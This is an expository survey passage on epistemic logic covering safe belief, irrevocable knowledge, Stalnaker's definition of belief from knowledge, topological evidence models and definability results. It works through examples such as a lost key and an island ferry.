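Stalnaker observed that S4.3 is the complete logic of □ on its own. Well-foundedness adds no principle for □, because any formula that is not a theorem of S4.3 fails in some finite model with a connected order, and every finite connected order is well-founded. Well-foundedness does yield Löb's axiom for the operator that quantifies over strictly more plausible worlds.

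Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, combine □ with K. They present □ as a version of the "indefeasible knowledge" of the philosopher Keith Lehrer, and give a complete set of axioms for the two operators. Besides propositional logic, it contains:

- closure under implication, for both K and □, and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so are Kφ and □φ;
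- factivity and both introspection principles for K, which make it an S5 operator;
- factivity and positive introspection for □, which make it an S4 operator;
- Kφ → □φ;
- (K(φ ∨ □ψ) ∧ K(ψ ∨ □φ)) → (Kφ ∨ Kψ).

The last axiom corresponds to connectedness. Suppose the antecedent is true but she knows neither φ nor ψ. Then φ is false at some u in the cell, and ψ is false at some v. The antecedent makes □ψ true at u and □φ true at v. If v ≽ u, then ψ is true at v, and if u ≽ v, then φ is true at u. By connectedness, at least one of these holds, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if some u and v in the cell are incomparable, let φ be false only at u and ψ false only at v. Then □ψ is true at u and □φ is true at v, so the antecedent is true, but she knows neither φ nor ψ.

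The S4.3 axiom is not in the list because it follows from the other axioms, and it is too weak to replace the last one, the mixed axiom. It requires only that any two worlds above a common world be comparable. Suppose the woman has ruled out the study and ranks the kitchen above both the hall and the bedroom, but cannot compare those two. No world lies below both, so the S4.3 axiom holds everywhere. The mixed axiom fails because, with φ as "not in the hall" and ψ as "not in the bedroom", its antecedent is true but she knows neither φ nor ψ.

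### Defining belief and conditional belief

Baltag and Smets do not need separate axioms for belief, because K and □ are enough to define it. Write ◇φ for ¬□¬φ, which means that φ is true at some world at least as plausible as the actual one. Then:

Bφ ↔ ◇□φ.

Suppose she believes φ at w, and let u be a most plausible world. Then u ≽ w, and φ is true at every world at least as plausible as u, since those worlds are also most plausible. So □φ is true at u, and ◇□φ is true at w. Conversely, suppose □φ is true at some u ≽ w. Every world in Best(w) is at least as plausible as u, so φ is true there, and she believes φ. For example, □ of "the key is in the kitchen" is true at k, so ◇□ of that sentence is true at s, even though the sentence itself is false at s. Lenzen's definition of conviction, ¬K¬Kφ, has the same form.

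Belief defined as ◇□ stays consistent even when no world is most plausible, because on a connected order ◇□φ agrees with the clause that Baltag, Renne and Smets use for such cases.

The definition of conditional belief uses K as well:

B^ψφ ↔ (¬K¬ψ → ¬K¬(ψ ∧ □(ψ → φ))).

The right-hand side means that if her cell contains any ψ-worlds, then it contains a ψ-world w such that φ is true at every ψ-world at least as plausible as w. If ψ is "the key is not in the kitchen" and φ is "the key is in the hall", then h is such a world. ψ is true at h, and the only worlds at least as plausible as h are k, where ψ is false, and h itself, where φ is true. So the formula correctly implies that she believes the key is in the hall on the condition that it is not in the kitchen.

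To prove the equivalence, suppose first that the cell contains no ψ-world. Then both sides are trivially true. Now suppose it contains at least one. If B^ψφ is true, let u be a most plausible ψ-world. Any ψ-world at least as plausible as u is also most plausible, so φ is true there, which makes □(ψ → φ) true at u. Conversely, let u be a ψ-world where □(ψ → φ) is true. By connectedness, every most plausible ψ-world is at least as plausible as u, so φ is true there.

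The definition needs K because the relevant ψ-world may be less plausible than the actual one. For example, if the condition is "not on the ground floor", the only ψ-world is b, but □ and ◇ reach only k, h and s from s. Van Benthem and Smets note that, with this definition, the longer law for conditional belief follows from the announcement law for □ and the simpler law for K.

Both definitions rely on connectedness. In the example with the kitchen and the hall incomparable above the study, □ of "in the kitchen" is true at k, and □ of "in the hall" is true at h. At s, then, ◇□ is true of both sentences, so she would count as believing that the key is in two rooms at once. The following formula gives the right result with or without connectedness, as long as the order is well-founded:

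B^ψφ ↔ K(ψ → ◇(ψ ∧ □(ψ → φ))).

In other words, for every ψ-world w in the cell, there is a ψ-world v at least as plausible as w such that φ is true at every ψ-world at least as plausible as v. When ψ is a tautology, this becomes Bφ ↔ K◇□φ. At k, ◇□ of "in the hall" is false, so she does not believe that the key is in the hall. Likewise, ◇□ of "in the kitchen" is false at h, so she does not believe that it is in the kitchen.

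### Strict orders, ties and incomparable worlds

If no two worlds in a cell are tied, v ≽ w holds exactly when v is w itself or v ≻ w. Safe belief then has a simple description in terms of [≻], the operator for strictly more plausible worlds:

□φ ↔ (φ ∧ [≻]φ).

Because the lost-key order has no ties, she safely believes φ in that example if φ is true and is also true at all strictly more plausible worlds. The formula has to include φ separately because [≻] is not factive, meaning that [≻]φ can be true at a world where φ is false.

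When worlds can tie in plausibility, φ ∧ [≻]φ can be true while □φ is false. Demey's model has two tied worlds, w and v, with φ true only at w. No world is strictly above w, so φ ∧ [≻]φ is true there. But □φ is false at w, and the agent does not even believe φ.

Excluding ties also gives □ a new principle, named after the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, which is the counterpart of Löb's axiom for a reflexive order:

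□(□(φ → □φ) → φ) → φ.

Suppose the antecedent is true at w but φ is false there. Let v be the most plausible world where φ is false among those at least as plausible as w. Then φ and □φ are true at every world more plausible than v. So φ → □φ is true at all these worlds, and also at v, because φ is false there. This makes □(φ → □φ) true at v, so by the antecedent φ is true at v, a contradiction. In the example with two tied worlds, the principle fails at w's neighbour v. The formula □(φ → □φ) is false at both worlds, so the antecedent is true at v, but φ is false there.

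A different problem arises in Demey's other model, where w and v are incomparable. There, □φ is true at w, but both worlds are most plausible, so the agent does not believe φ, and "safe belief" would not imply belief. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* therefore gives a broader clause for such orders, which requires φ to be true at every world in the cell that is not strictly less plausible than the actual one, including any incomparable with it.

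The broader clause implies belief, and the theorem about true propositions holds for it without connectedness, but it does not guarantee positive introspection. Suppose the woman has ruled out the study, ranks the kitchen above the bedroom, and cannot compare the hall with either. If the key is in the kitchen, only k and h matter, so she safely believes that it is on the ground floor. If it is in the hall, b matters too, so she does not safely believe this. Since h matters at k, she does not safely believe at k that she safely believes the key is on the ground floor.

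## How does Stalnaker define belief from knowledge?

In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, Stalnaker (2006) starts from axioms about knowledge and belief and proves from them that a strong kind of belief can be defined from knowledge alone. Baltag and Smets instead define belief from K and □, which both depend on a model that already contains a plausibility order.

Stalnaker's definition reverses the usual direction. Since Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, most epistemologists have started from belief and looked for the missing condition. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues say in *A Topological Approach to Full Belief* (2018) that they know of no formal account before Stalnaker's that derives belief by weakening knowledge. However, Lenzen's 1979 definition of conviction has the same form as Stalnaker's definition.

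### The axioms

K_S stands for Stalnaker's notion of knowledge, which differs from irrevocable knowledge, and B for his notion of belief. The system has eight axioms and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is K_Sφ.

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Closure under implication | K_S(φ → ψ) → (K_Sφ → K_Sψ) |
| Factivity | K_Sφ → φ |
| Positive introspection (KK) | K_Sφ → K_SK_Sφ |
| Consistency of belief | Bφ → ¬B¬φ |
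| She knows what she believes | Bφ → K_SBφ |
| She knows what she does not believe | ¬Bφ → K_S¬Bφ |
| Knowledge implies belief | K_Sφ → Bφ |
| Full belief | Bφ → BK_Sφ |

The first three axioms and the rule make K_S an S4 operator. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, point out that Stalnaker accepts KK only provisionally. They explain the two axioms about knowing one's own beliefs by saying that an agent has access to her beliefs, which are states of her own mind, but whether she knows something depends on whether it is true, which she cannot check directly. Consistency is the only axiom that concerns belief alone, so all the other laws of belief have to come from its connections with knowledge.

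The last axiom expresses Stalnaker's notion of belief as subjective certainty. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, contrast two uses of "believe". Someone who says "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure" is not certain, so the axiom does not apply to her. Someone who believes that nothing travels faster than light is usually certain, and would also say that she knows it. The axiom's converse, BK_Sφ → Bφ, also holds in the system, so the agent believes φ exactly when she believes that she knows φ. Özgün (2013), in *Topological Models for Belief and Belief Revision*, concludes from this that the agent cannot tell such a belief apart from knowledge.

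Stalnaker calls this attitude "strong belief", but game theorists already use that phrase for the different attitude described in the previous section. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues therefore call Stalnaker's notion "full belief", partly because it resembles Bas van Fraassen's earlier probabilistic notion of the same name.

### Why negative introspection fails

Stalnaker rejects negative introspection for much the same reason Lenzen did in the Columbus example. A card player who mistakes a jack for a queen is certain that she holds a queen, but does not know it. Stalnaker writes that she could not know that she lacked this knowledge "without having inconsistent beliefs", because by the full belief axiom she believes that she has it.

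On this argument, anyone who accepts the other axioms must reject negative introspection if they allow that someone with consistent beliefs can hold even one false belief with certainty.

### Belief as the possibility of knowledge

The formula ¬K_S¬φ means that φ is compatible with what she knows. The central theorem of the system is:

Bφ ↔ ¬K_S¬K_Sφ.

She believes φ if and only if it is compatible with what she knows that she knows φ. For the direction from left to right:

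1. Bφ, by assumption.
2. BK_Sφ, by full belief.
3. ¬B¬K_Sφ, by the consistency of belief.
4. ¬K_S¬K_Sφ, because if she knew that she did not know φ, she would also believe it.

For the other direction, we show that if she does not believe φ, she knows that she does not know φ:

1. ¬Bφ, by assumption.
2. K_S¬Bφ, because she knows what she does not believe.
3. K_S(¬Bφ → ¬K_Sφ), because "knowledge implies belief", turned around, is a theorem, and she knows all theorems.
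4. K_S¬K_Sφ, by closure.

The theorem also implies that negative introspection fails for φ, meaning that ¬K_Sφ and ¬K_S¬K_Sφ are both true, exactly when she believes φ without knowing it. If she has no opinion about a card, for example, she knows that she does not know what it is.

The proof did not use the axiom Bφ → K_SBφ, which is redundant because we can derive it from Stalnaker's other axioms. Suppose Bφ. Then BK_Sφ holds by full belief, and ¬B¬K_Sφ follows by consistency. By the theorem applied to ¬K_Sφ, B¬K_Sφ is equivalent to ¬K_S¬K_S¬K_Sφ, so its negation is equivalent to K_S¬K_S¬K_Sφ. The part after the first K_S is equivalent to Bφ, so she knows that she believes φ.

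### The resulting logics of knowledge and belief

Stalnaker assumes only S4 for knowledge, but, as in Lenzen's logic of conviction, the consistency of belief adds the S4.2 axiom:

¬K_S¬K_Sφ → K_S¬K_S¬φ.

The axiom corresponds to directedness of the accessibility relation, which means that if x and y are accessible from w, some world u is accessible from both.

- If the relation is directed and ¬K_S¬K_Sφ is true at w, then K_Sφ is true at some x accessible from w. For any y accessible from w, some u is accessible from both x and y. Since φ is true at u, ¬K_S¬φ is true at y, so K_S¬K_S¬φ is true at w.
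- If x and y are accessible from w but no world is accessible from both, let φ be true at exactly the worlds accessible from x. Then K_Sφ is true at x, but φ is false at every world accessible from y, so the axiom fails at w.

The theorems of S4.2 are exactly the formulas valid on reflexive, transitive and directed frames.

We can also start from S4.2, define Bφ as ¬K_S¬K_Sφ, and recover all of Stalnaker's axioms. Consistency of belief is the S4.2 axiom rewritten using this definition. Knowledge implies belief because, by factivity, someone who knows φ does not know that she does not know it. Full belief holds because, by KK, K_Sφ implies K_SK_Sφ, so if the first is compatible with what she knows, so is the second. If she does not believe φ, then K_S¬K_Sφ is true, and KK gives K_SK_S¬K_Sφ, so she knows that she does not believe φ. The remaining axiom, Bφ → K_SBφ, follows as before.

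Belief obeys KD45. Consistency is an axiom, and both introspection principles for belief follow as they did in plausibility models. She believes every theorem because she knows every theorem. By the definition of belief, she also believes whatever follows from any single belief of hers. What remains is to show that she can combine two beliefs, so that Bφ and Bψ together imply B(φ ∧ ψ). Klein, Roy and Gratzl found a proof that does without KK. A shorter argument also avoids it:

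1. Bφ implies BK_Sφ, by full belief. By the central theorem, K_SK_Sφ is then compatible with what she knows.
2. Bψ implies K_SBψ. So K_SK_Sφ and Bψ are jointly compatible with what she knows.
3. K_SK_Sφ and Bψ imply B(φ ∧ ψ). If Bψ is true, K_Sψ is compatible with what she knows. If she also knows K_Sφ, then K_Sφ ∧ K_Sψ is compatible with what she knows, and this is equivalent to K_S(φ ∧ ψ).
4. So B(φ ∧ ψ) is compatible with what she knows. If it were false, she would know that it was false, so it is true.

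Stalnaker's system adds no law of belief beyond KD45. In any KD45 model, all of Stalnaker's axioms hold if K_Sφ is interpreted as true belief, φ ∧ Bφ. For example, the full belief axiom, Bφ → BK_Sφ, holds because Bφ implies BBφ, so an agent who believes φ also believes φ ∧ Bφ. Any formula about belief alone that fails in some KD45 model therefore also fails in a model of Stalnaker's axioms.

### Knowledge is more than true belief

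The axioms allow us to read knowledge as true belief, but do not require it. Klein, Roy and Gratzl show this with a three-world model that has the same structure as the top of the lost-key ranking. Let k, h and s be the worlds where the key is in the kitchen, the hall and the study, and let s be the actual world.

| World | In a room with a window? | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|
| s (actual) | yes | s, h, k |
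| h | no | h, k |
| k | yes | k |

The relation is reflexive and transitive, and it is directed because k is accessible from every world. At k, the woman knows that the key is in a room with a window. Since k is accessible from s, her knowing this is compatible with what she knows at s, so she believes it at s. The belief is true at s, but she does not know it there, because h is also accessible from s and the hall has no window.

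If we remove the arrow from s to h, she then knows at s that there is a window. Her full beliefs stay the same at every world, since in both models she believes whatever is true at k. So full belief does not determine knowledge, although knowledge determines full belief. This agrees with Halpern, Samet and Segev's earlier result that belief does not implicitly define knowledge in S4.4 or weaker logics.

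### What happens without KK

Timothy Williamson objects to KK, as a later section explains, so it matters how much of Stalnaker's account holds without the principle. Klein, Roy and Gratzl compare two ways of dropping it. One keeps Stalnaker's axioms about belief, and the other keeps only the definition of belief. With KK the two systems have the same theorems, but without it their theorems differ.

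If we drop KK and keep Stalnaker's other axioms, the logic of belief does not change. The proofs of the central theorem and of KD45 above never used KK, and a system with fewer axioms cannot prove more about belief than the original. The logic of knowledge does change. Suppose a model has four worlds, where every world has access to itself and to w₄, w₁ also has access to w₂, and w₂ also has access to w₃. At every world, the agent believes exactly what is true at w₄. All of Stalnaker's axioms except KK hold. If p is false only at w₃, she knows p at w₁ but not at w₂, so at w₁ she does not know that she knows p.

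If we keep only the definition, the starting point is KT.2, which contains closure, factivity, the rule for theorems and the S4.2 axiom, but not KK. Its frames are reflexive and directed. Belief then loses closure under conjunction. The counterexample again has four worlds:

| World | p | q | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true or false | true or false | w₁, w₂, w₃ |
| w₂ | true | false | w₂, w₄ |
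| w₃ | false | true | w₃, w₄ |
| w₄ | true | true | w₄ |

The frame is directed, because w₄ is accessible from both w₂ and w₃. At w₂ the agent knows p, and at w₃ she knows q. Both worlds are accessible from w₁, so at w₁ she believes p and believes q. To believe p ∧ q at w₁, she would have to know it at some world accessible from w₁. She knows it only at w₄, which is not accessible from w₁, so she does not believe it. If the relation were transitive, w₄ would be accessible from w₁ and the counterexample would fail.

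Introspection fails in the same model. She believes p ∧ q at both w₂ and w₄, so at w₂ she knows that she believes it. At w₁ she therefore believes that she believes p ∧ q, but she does not believe it there. This violates the axiom that if she does not believe something, she knows that she does not believe it. We can no longer derive that axiom from the definition.

She still cannot believe a Moore sentence about herself, p ∧ ¬Bp. If she did, she would know it at some accessible world. She would then know p there and therefore believe it, but ¬Bp would also be true there because knowledge is factive. Klein, Roy and Gratzl prove that a complete set of axioms for this kind of belief needs an infinite series of such constraints. The other principles require only that she believe all theorems and whatever follows from any single belief, and that she never believe both a proposition and its negation.

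It is hard to say what attitude this logic describes. Suppose a company will hire exactly two of a hundred applicants. The logic allows someone to believe of each applicant that this applicant will get a job. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but no three can. The chances she assigns the applicants must add up to 2, so at least one applicant has a chance of at most 2%. She believes that this applicant will get a job and does not believe the opposite, although the opposite has a probability of at least 98%. Such belief is neither certainty nor even high confidence. KD45, by contrast, is exactly the logic of belief as probability 1. Anyone who rejects KK but wants to keep belief as certainty should therefore keep Stalnaker's axioms, which still entail the definition, rather than start from the definition.

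### Evidence in hand and evidence one could find

The axioms so far leave open what knowledge consists in. *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2013) connects it with evidence. A piece of evidence is a set of worlds, and it is true at a world if it contains that world. An agent knows φ if some true piece of evidence entails φ. The pieces form a topology, which means that the empty set and the set of all worlds are pieces, and so are the intersection of finitely many pieces and the union of any number of them.

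Suppose the worlds are a person's possible heights, and each measurement gives a range that excludes its endpoints. If she is 70.3 inches tall, the range from 70.2 to 70.4 is true evidence that she is taller than 70 inches. If she is exactly 70 inches tall, every range that contains her height includes heights below 70, so no true evidence establishes that she is taller than 70 inches. Every such range also includes heights above 70, where there would be such evidence, so no true evidence establishes that there is none, and negative introspection fails at that height.

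At exactly 70 inches, though, what she knows is compatible with her knowing that she is taller than 70 inches, and also with her knowing that she is shorter. By the definition of belief, she then believes both, which violates consistency. Baltag and colleagues identify the topologies that avoid this problem. In these topologies, if evidence can establish a proposition whenever it is true, then evidence can also establish "no true evidence refutes this proposition" whenever that is true. Mathematicians call these spaces extremally disconnected. Models with a reflexive, transitive and directed relation are a special case.

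Suppose that what an agent knows and believes depends only on which worlds a proposition contains. Baltag and colleagues also prove that such an interpretation satisfies Stalnaker's axioms if and only if it comes from a topology of this kind. The axioms therefore do not presuppose a plausibility order, or even an accessibility relation.

Bjorndahl and Özgün argue that the term "available evidence" is ambiguous. Suppose someone has measured her height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch. Her evidence in hand rules out a height of 6 feet, so she knows that she is shorter than that, and surely she believes it too. "Knowledge implies belief" is therefore plausible for evidence in hand. The principle of full belief is not, because she can be certain of something without being certain that her present evidence guarantees it.

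The full belief axiom becomes plausible if knowing φ requires only that there is evidence for φ that the agent could find. The axiom then means that an agent who is certain of φ is also certain that there is evidence for it. But "knowledge implies belief" then loses its support, because undiscovered evidence need not affect what the agent believes. Each axiom is reasonable for a different notion of knowledge, but Stalnaker's system needs both to hold for the same notion.

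As Bjorndahl and Özgün acknowledge, this objection assumes that an agent always knows what evidence she has and what it entails. The card player does not know this, since she thinks she has seen a queen and so is certain that her evidence settles the matter. If people can be wrong about their own evidence, full belief can also be reasonable for evidence they already have. The objection is therefore stronger for measurements with a stated margin of error than for misperception.

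Bjorndahl and Özgün's repair uses three operators. K stands for what her evidence in hand entails and obeys S5, since they take that evidence to be transparent to her. A second operator expresses that φ is knowable, meaning that some true evidence would establish it. They write it as □, but Eφ avoids confusion with safe belief. E obeys S4, and whatever she knows is knowable: Kφ → Eφ. Belief is closed under implication and has five further axioms:

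| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| She knows what she believes | Bφ → KBφ |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kφ → Bφ |
| Responsible belief | Bφ → BEφ |
| Weak factivity | Bφ → ¬E¬φ |
| Confident belief | B(Eφ ∨ E¬Eφ) |

Responsible belief replaces full belief. Under responsible belief, if the agent is certain of φ, she is certain that φ is knowable. Under weak factivity, she does not believe anything that true evidence could refute. Under confident belief, she is certain that φ is either knowable or knowably unknowable, so she is certain that she is not in a borderline case, such as a height of exactly 70 inches. All five formulas are theorems of Stalnaker's system if we write K_S for both K and E.

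Belief is again definable, now from knowledge and knowability:

Bφ ↔ K¬E¬Eφ.

From left to right, Bφ implies BEφ by responsible belief, and BEφ implies ¬E¬Eφ by weak factivity. Since the agent knows that she believes φ, she also knows this consequence, which gives K¬E¬Eφ. From right to left, K¬E¬Eφ implies B¬E¬Eφ, because she believes what she knows. By confident belief, she also believes that Eφ or E¬Eφ. Since she believes ¬E¬Eφ, she believes Eφ, and therefore φ. The laws of belief are again exactly those of KD45. In this system the topology need not be extremally disconnected.

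The definition requires weak factivity, which is a strong assumption. The counterpart of weak factivity in Stalnaker's system, Bφ → ¬K_S¬φ, only rules out the agent believing what she knows to be false. Weak factivity replaces knowledge with knowability, so it rules out many ordinary mistakes. Suppose her measurement puts her between 69 and 71 inches, she is certain that she is taller than 70, and she is in fact 69.3 inches tall. A finer measurement would show that she is wrong, so weak factivity rules out her belief. Since she knows what she believes, the axiom even implies that she is certain of φ only if she knows that no true evidence could refute it.

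Bjorndahl and Özgün also study weaker logics without weak factivity or confident belief. In their basic version, the agent has a conjecture, a piece of evidence within the range that her current evidence leaves open. She believes whatever is true throughout the conjecture, and the conjecture may be false. If she conjectures that she is between 70 and 70.5 inches tall, she can be wrongly certain that she is taller than 70 inches and that a finer measurement would confirm it. Responsible belief and "knowledge implies belief" still hold. But two people in the same world with the same evidence can make different conjectures, so knowledge and knowability no longer determine what someone believes.

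## Do Stalnaker's logic and safe belief describe the same thing?

Safe belief, □, satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms, but it differs from his notion of knowledge, K_S, because it also satisfies a law that does not follow from them. The law holds because a plausibility order ranks any two worlds in a cell against each other, which Stalnaker's system does not require. Belief has the same form in both, ¬K_S¬K_S in Stalnaker's logic and ◇□, short for ¬□¬□, in a plausibility model.

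### Safe belief satisfies Stalnaker's axioms

Write □ for K_S in each axiom, and let B stand for truth at all the most plausible worlds of the cell. Every axiom then holds in every plausibility model, for reasons that earlier sections gave in full:

| Axiom, with □ for K_S | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | □ means truth throughout a set of worlds |
| □φ → φ | the order is reflexive |
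| □φ → □□φ | the order is transitive |
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | every cell has a most plausible world |
| Bφ → □Bφ | she irrevocably knows what she believes, and K implies □ |
| ¬Bφ → □¬Bφ | she irrevocably knows what she does not believe, and K implies □ |
| □φ → Bφ | the most plausible worlds are at least as plausible as the actual one |
| Bφ → B□φ | only other most plausible worlds are as plausible as a most plausible one |

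The rule for theorems holds too, so everything that follows from Stalnaker's axioms is true of safe belief.

The woman who lost her key can say that she believes it is in the kitchen but does not know it, so the last row may look surprising. She is right if knowledge means K, but if it means □, she believes that she does know it. B is therefore full belief relative to □ and mere belief relative to K, and the full belief axiom does not by itself imply that an agent is certain of anything.

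### Two unrelated propositions

Stalnaker's frames are reflexive, transitive and directed. A connected order is directed because if x and y are both above w, one of them is at least as plausible as the other, and so it is above both. But a directed order need not be connected, and there is a counterexample with four worlds.

Suppose a visitor to an island believes that the ferry is running (f), that the shop is open (s), and that the two are unrelated. Each world is named by two digits, the first of which is 1 if f is true there and the second 1 if s is true there. Let v ≽ w hold when whichever of f and s are true at w are also true at v.

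| World | Worlds at least as plausible | Which of f and s she knows (K_S) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | both |
| 01 | 01, 11 | s |
| 10 | 10, 11 | f |
| 00 | all four | neither |

World 11 is at the top and 00 at the bottom, while 01 and 10 are incomparable. The order is directed because 11 is above every other world. At each world, ◇□φ is true exactly when φ is true at 11, so she believes both f and s in all four. The same holds for □◇φ, so the S4.2 axiom, ◇□φ → □◇φ, is true everywhere, as are the rest of Stalnaker's axioms.

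The S4.3 axiom fails at 00. With f and s in it, the axiom is:

□(□f → s) ∨ □(□s → f).

At 10, □f is true and s is false, so the left half is false at 00. At 01, □s is true and f is false, so the right half is also false at 00. Since all of Stalnaker's axioms hold in this model, the S4.3 axiom does not follow from them.

This instance of the axiom means that either she knows that if she knows the ferry is running, the shop is open, or she knows that if she knows the shop is open, the ferry is running. There seems to be no reason why anyone must know either conditional when the two matters are unrelated. The axiom holds for safe belief only because a connected order always ranks an error about the ferry against an error about the shop by plausibility.

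This comparison can make her lose knowledge. Suppose 01 is actual, so the shop is open but there is no ferry. On the original order she knows s, because s is true at both 01 and 11. Now suppose she ranks 10 above 01, which gives the order 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 00. She no longer knows that the shop is open, because s is false at 10, which is now more plausible than the actual world. She still believes it, and it is still true. A radical upgrade with f, which is false at 01, would produce the same order, so a false message about the ferry can remove her knowledge about the shop. But she can also lose this knowledge without any message, just by comparing two worlds she had not compared before.

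Under the opposite ranking, 01 ≻ 10, she still knows s at 01 but no longer knows f at 10. If the two worlds are tied, she loses both pieces of knowledge. So no connected order with 11 at the top and 00 at the bottom allows her to know both s at 01 and f at 10, but Stalnaker's system does.

According to Baltag and colleagues, Stalnaker assumes a connected order when he adds AGM belief revision to the system, and the logic of knowledge then becomes S4.3. He regards this as a special case and defends S4.2 as the logic of knowledge in general. Their own topological account keeps S4.2, but its conditional beliefs satisfy only the first six AGM postulates. It therefore loses the eighth, which is the source of rational monotonicity.

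Safe belief also differs from true belief, whose logic, S4.4, includes negative introspection for truths. The lost key example shows that this principle fails for □. Let φ be the proposition that the key is in a room with a window, which is true at the study world. She does not safely believe φ there, but she does at the more plausible kitchen world, so □¬□φ is false at the study world. Each logic in the series S4.2, S4.3, S4.4, S5 therefore has all the theorems of the one before it and some more.

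### When several worlds are at the top

Suppose the shopkeeper is also the ferry's only pilot, so the ferry cannot run while the shop is open, and the visitor's information includes this. That rules out world 11. Worlds 01 and 10 are now both at the top, still incomparable, and 00 is below them. The order is no longer directed, since no world is above both 01 and 10.

The two accounts of belief now disagree, as they did when the woman could not compare the kitchen with the hall. If belief is truth at all the top worlds, she believes only that exactly one of f and s is true. If belief is ◇□, then at 00 she believes f and she believes s, but she does not believe f ∧ s, which is false at every world. Her beliefs are therefore not closed under conjunction. She even believes both f and ¬f, since □¬f is true at 01.

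Neither account preserves all of Stalnaker's axioms:

- With truth at all the top worlds, only "knowledge implies belief" fails. At 01, □s is true, but she does not believe s, because s is false at 10.
- With ◇□, consistency fails at 00, and so does the principle that she knows what she believes. She believes s at 00 but not at 10, which is above 00, so at 00 she does not know that she believes it.

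Directedness prevents the disagreement. If x and y are top worlds above the same world w, then by directedness some world u is at least as plausible as both. Nothing is strictly more plausible than x or y, so u is exactly as plausible as each of them, and x and y are equally plausible. In a finite directed model, ◇□φ is therefore true at w exactly when φ is true at all the top worlds above w.

### What irrevocable knowledge adds

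In Stalnaker's language, whether a formula is true at a world depends only on the worlds at least as plausible as that one. Every formula built with K_S and B therefore has the same truth value at 11 in the original four-world model as in a model whose only world is 11. But Kf, which means that the visitor's information guarantees that the ferry is running, is true at 11 in the one-world model and false at 11 in the original. So no formula of Stalnaker's language is equivalent to Kf.

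The language therefore cannot express how she would revise her beliefs either. In *Bisimulation for conditional modalities*, Baltag and Ciná (2016) prove that belief and safe belief together do not define conditional belief. The lost key can illustrate their two models, which have two worlds each. In both models, the key is in the kitchen and the woman ranks the kitchen first. The only other room she considers possible is the study in the first model and the hall in the second. At the kitchen world, she believes and safely believes the same things in both models. However, conditional on the key not being in the kitchen, she believes it is in the study in the first model but not in the second.

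Adding K removes this limitation, because K covers the whole cell, including the worlds below the actual one. In Stalnaker's frames, the cells can be defined from the existing plausibility order: two worlds share a cell when some world is at least as plausible as both. This relation is reflexive and symmetric, and directedness makes it transitive. If u is above x and y, and v is above y and z, then u and v are both above y, so some world t is above both u and v, and hence above x and z. In the four-world model, all the worlds share one cell, since 11 is above each of them.

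### Can conditional belief replace safe belief?

Safe belief cannot be defined from K and conditional belief, as the lost-key model already showed. Demey proves this with a pair of models from an earlier section, where two worlds are incomparable in one model and tied in the other. The proof depends on the standard clause for □, which excludes worlds incomparable with the actual one. Under the broader clause, which includes them, the agent lacks the safe belief in both models, so the pair no longer shows that □ adds expressive power.

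A pair with connected orders avoids this problem. Let "in a room with a window" be the only basic sentence:

| Model | Order | Actual world | Does she safely believe there is a window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | kitchen ≻ hall | kitchen | yes |
| Three rooms | kitchen ≻ hall ≻ study | study | no |

The kitchen and the study have windows and the hall has none. Logicians use a bisimulation to show that every formula built with K and conditional belief has the same truth value at the two actual worlds. A bisimulation links worlds of one model to worlds of another so that the same basic sentences are true at linked worlds and any step from one has a matching step from the other. Steps for K go to worlds in the same cell, and steps for □ under the standard clause go to worlds at least as plausible. Linked worlds then satisfy the same formulas built with the operators whose steps are matched.

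Conditional belief is harder to handle because each condition has its own most plausible worlds. Demey's first definition required a match for every formula that could serve as a condition. To use it, one already had to know which formulas were true at which worlds, which is what the definition was meant to help find out. Baltag and Ciná replace formulas with sets of worlds. If X is a set in one model and X′ a set in the other, and everything linked to a member of either set is in the other set, then every most plausible world of X must be linked to a most plausible world of X′, and vice versa.

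In the example, we can link the kitchen of the two-room model to both the kitchen and the study of the three-room model, and link the two halls. If a set of worlds in the smaller model contains the kitchen, the matching set in the larger model contains both the kitchen and the study, but its most plausible world is the kitchen, so the study never affects conditional belief. K and conditional belief therefore give the same results at the two actual worlds, but safe belief does not. Baltag and Ciná prove that strong belief is also undefinable from conditional belief, and the same two models distinguish these operators. She strongly believes that there is a window in the two-room model, but not in the three-room model, where the study is less plausible than the hall.

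Andersen and colleagues define safe belief differently, and under their clause this pair shows no difference. They first adjust the order by moving worlds in the same cell that K and conditional belief cannot distinguish up to the level of the most plausible among them. In the three-room model, the study moves up to the level of the kitchen, and the hall ends up below both. In the study, she then safely believes that there is a window. This fits the idea that a safe belief survives learning any truth, provided we count only truths expressible in the language of K and conditional belief.

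Under the standard clause, one can keep adding rooms to the bottom of the order, alternately with and without a window, and each new model differs from all the earlier ones because formulas with nested ◇ operators can express the number of changes. Under the adjusted clause, all these models reduce to the two-room model, and with one agent and finitely many basic sentences, only finitely many models differ from one another. This makes it decidable whether a single agent has a plan that reaches a given goal, which is why Andersen and colleagues took up the question.

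Safe belief is still not definable under their clause, but the proof has to change. Suppose the language gains a second basic sentence, "in a room with a fireplace", which is true at just one of the kitchen and the study in the first model, and at no world in the second. The two rooms now differ in the first model, so the order stays as it was, and in the study she does not safely believe that there is a window. In the second model she does. A formula of K and conditional belief that does not mention fireplaces has the same truth value in both models, so it cannot define safe belief. Any proposed definition is finite and the language has infinitely many basic sentences, so we can always pick a basic sentence that the definition does not mention. Since K and □ do define conditional belief, the language of safe belief is strictly more expressive than the language of conditional belief. Andersen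 and colleagues had predicted in an earlier paper that the two would be equally expressive.

This dependence on vocabulary is a reason to prefer the standard clause in a theory of knowledge, because whether someone safely believes that a room has a window should not depend on whether the modeller's language has a word for fireplaces.

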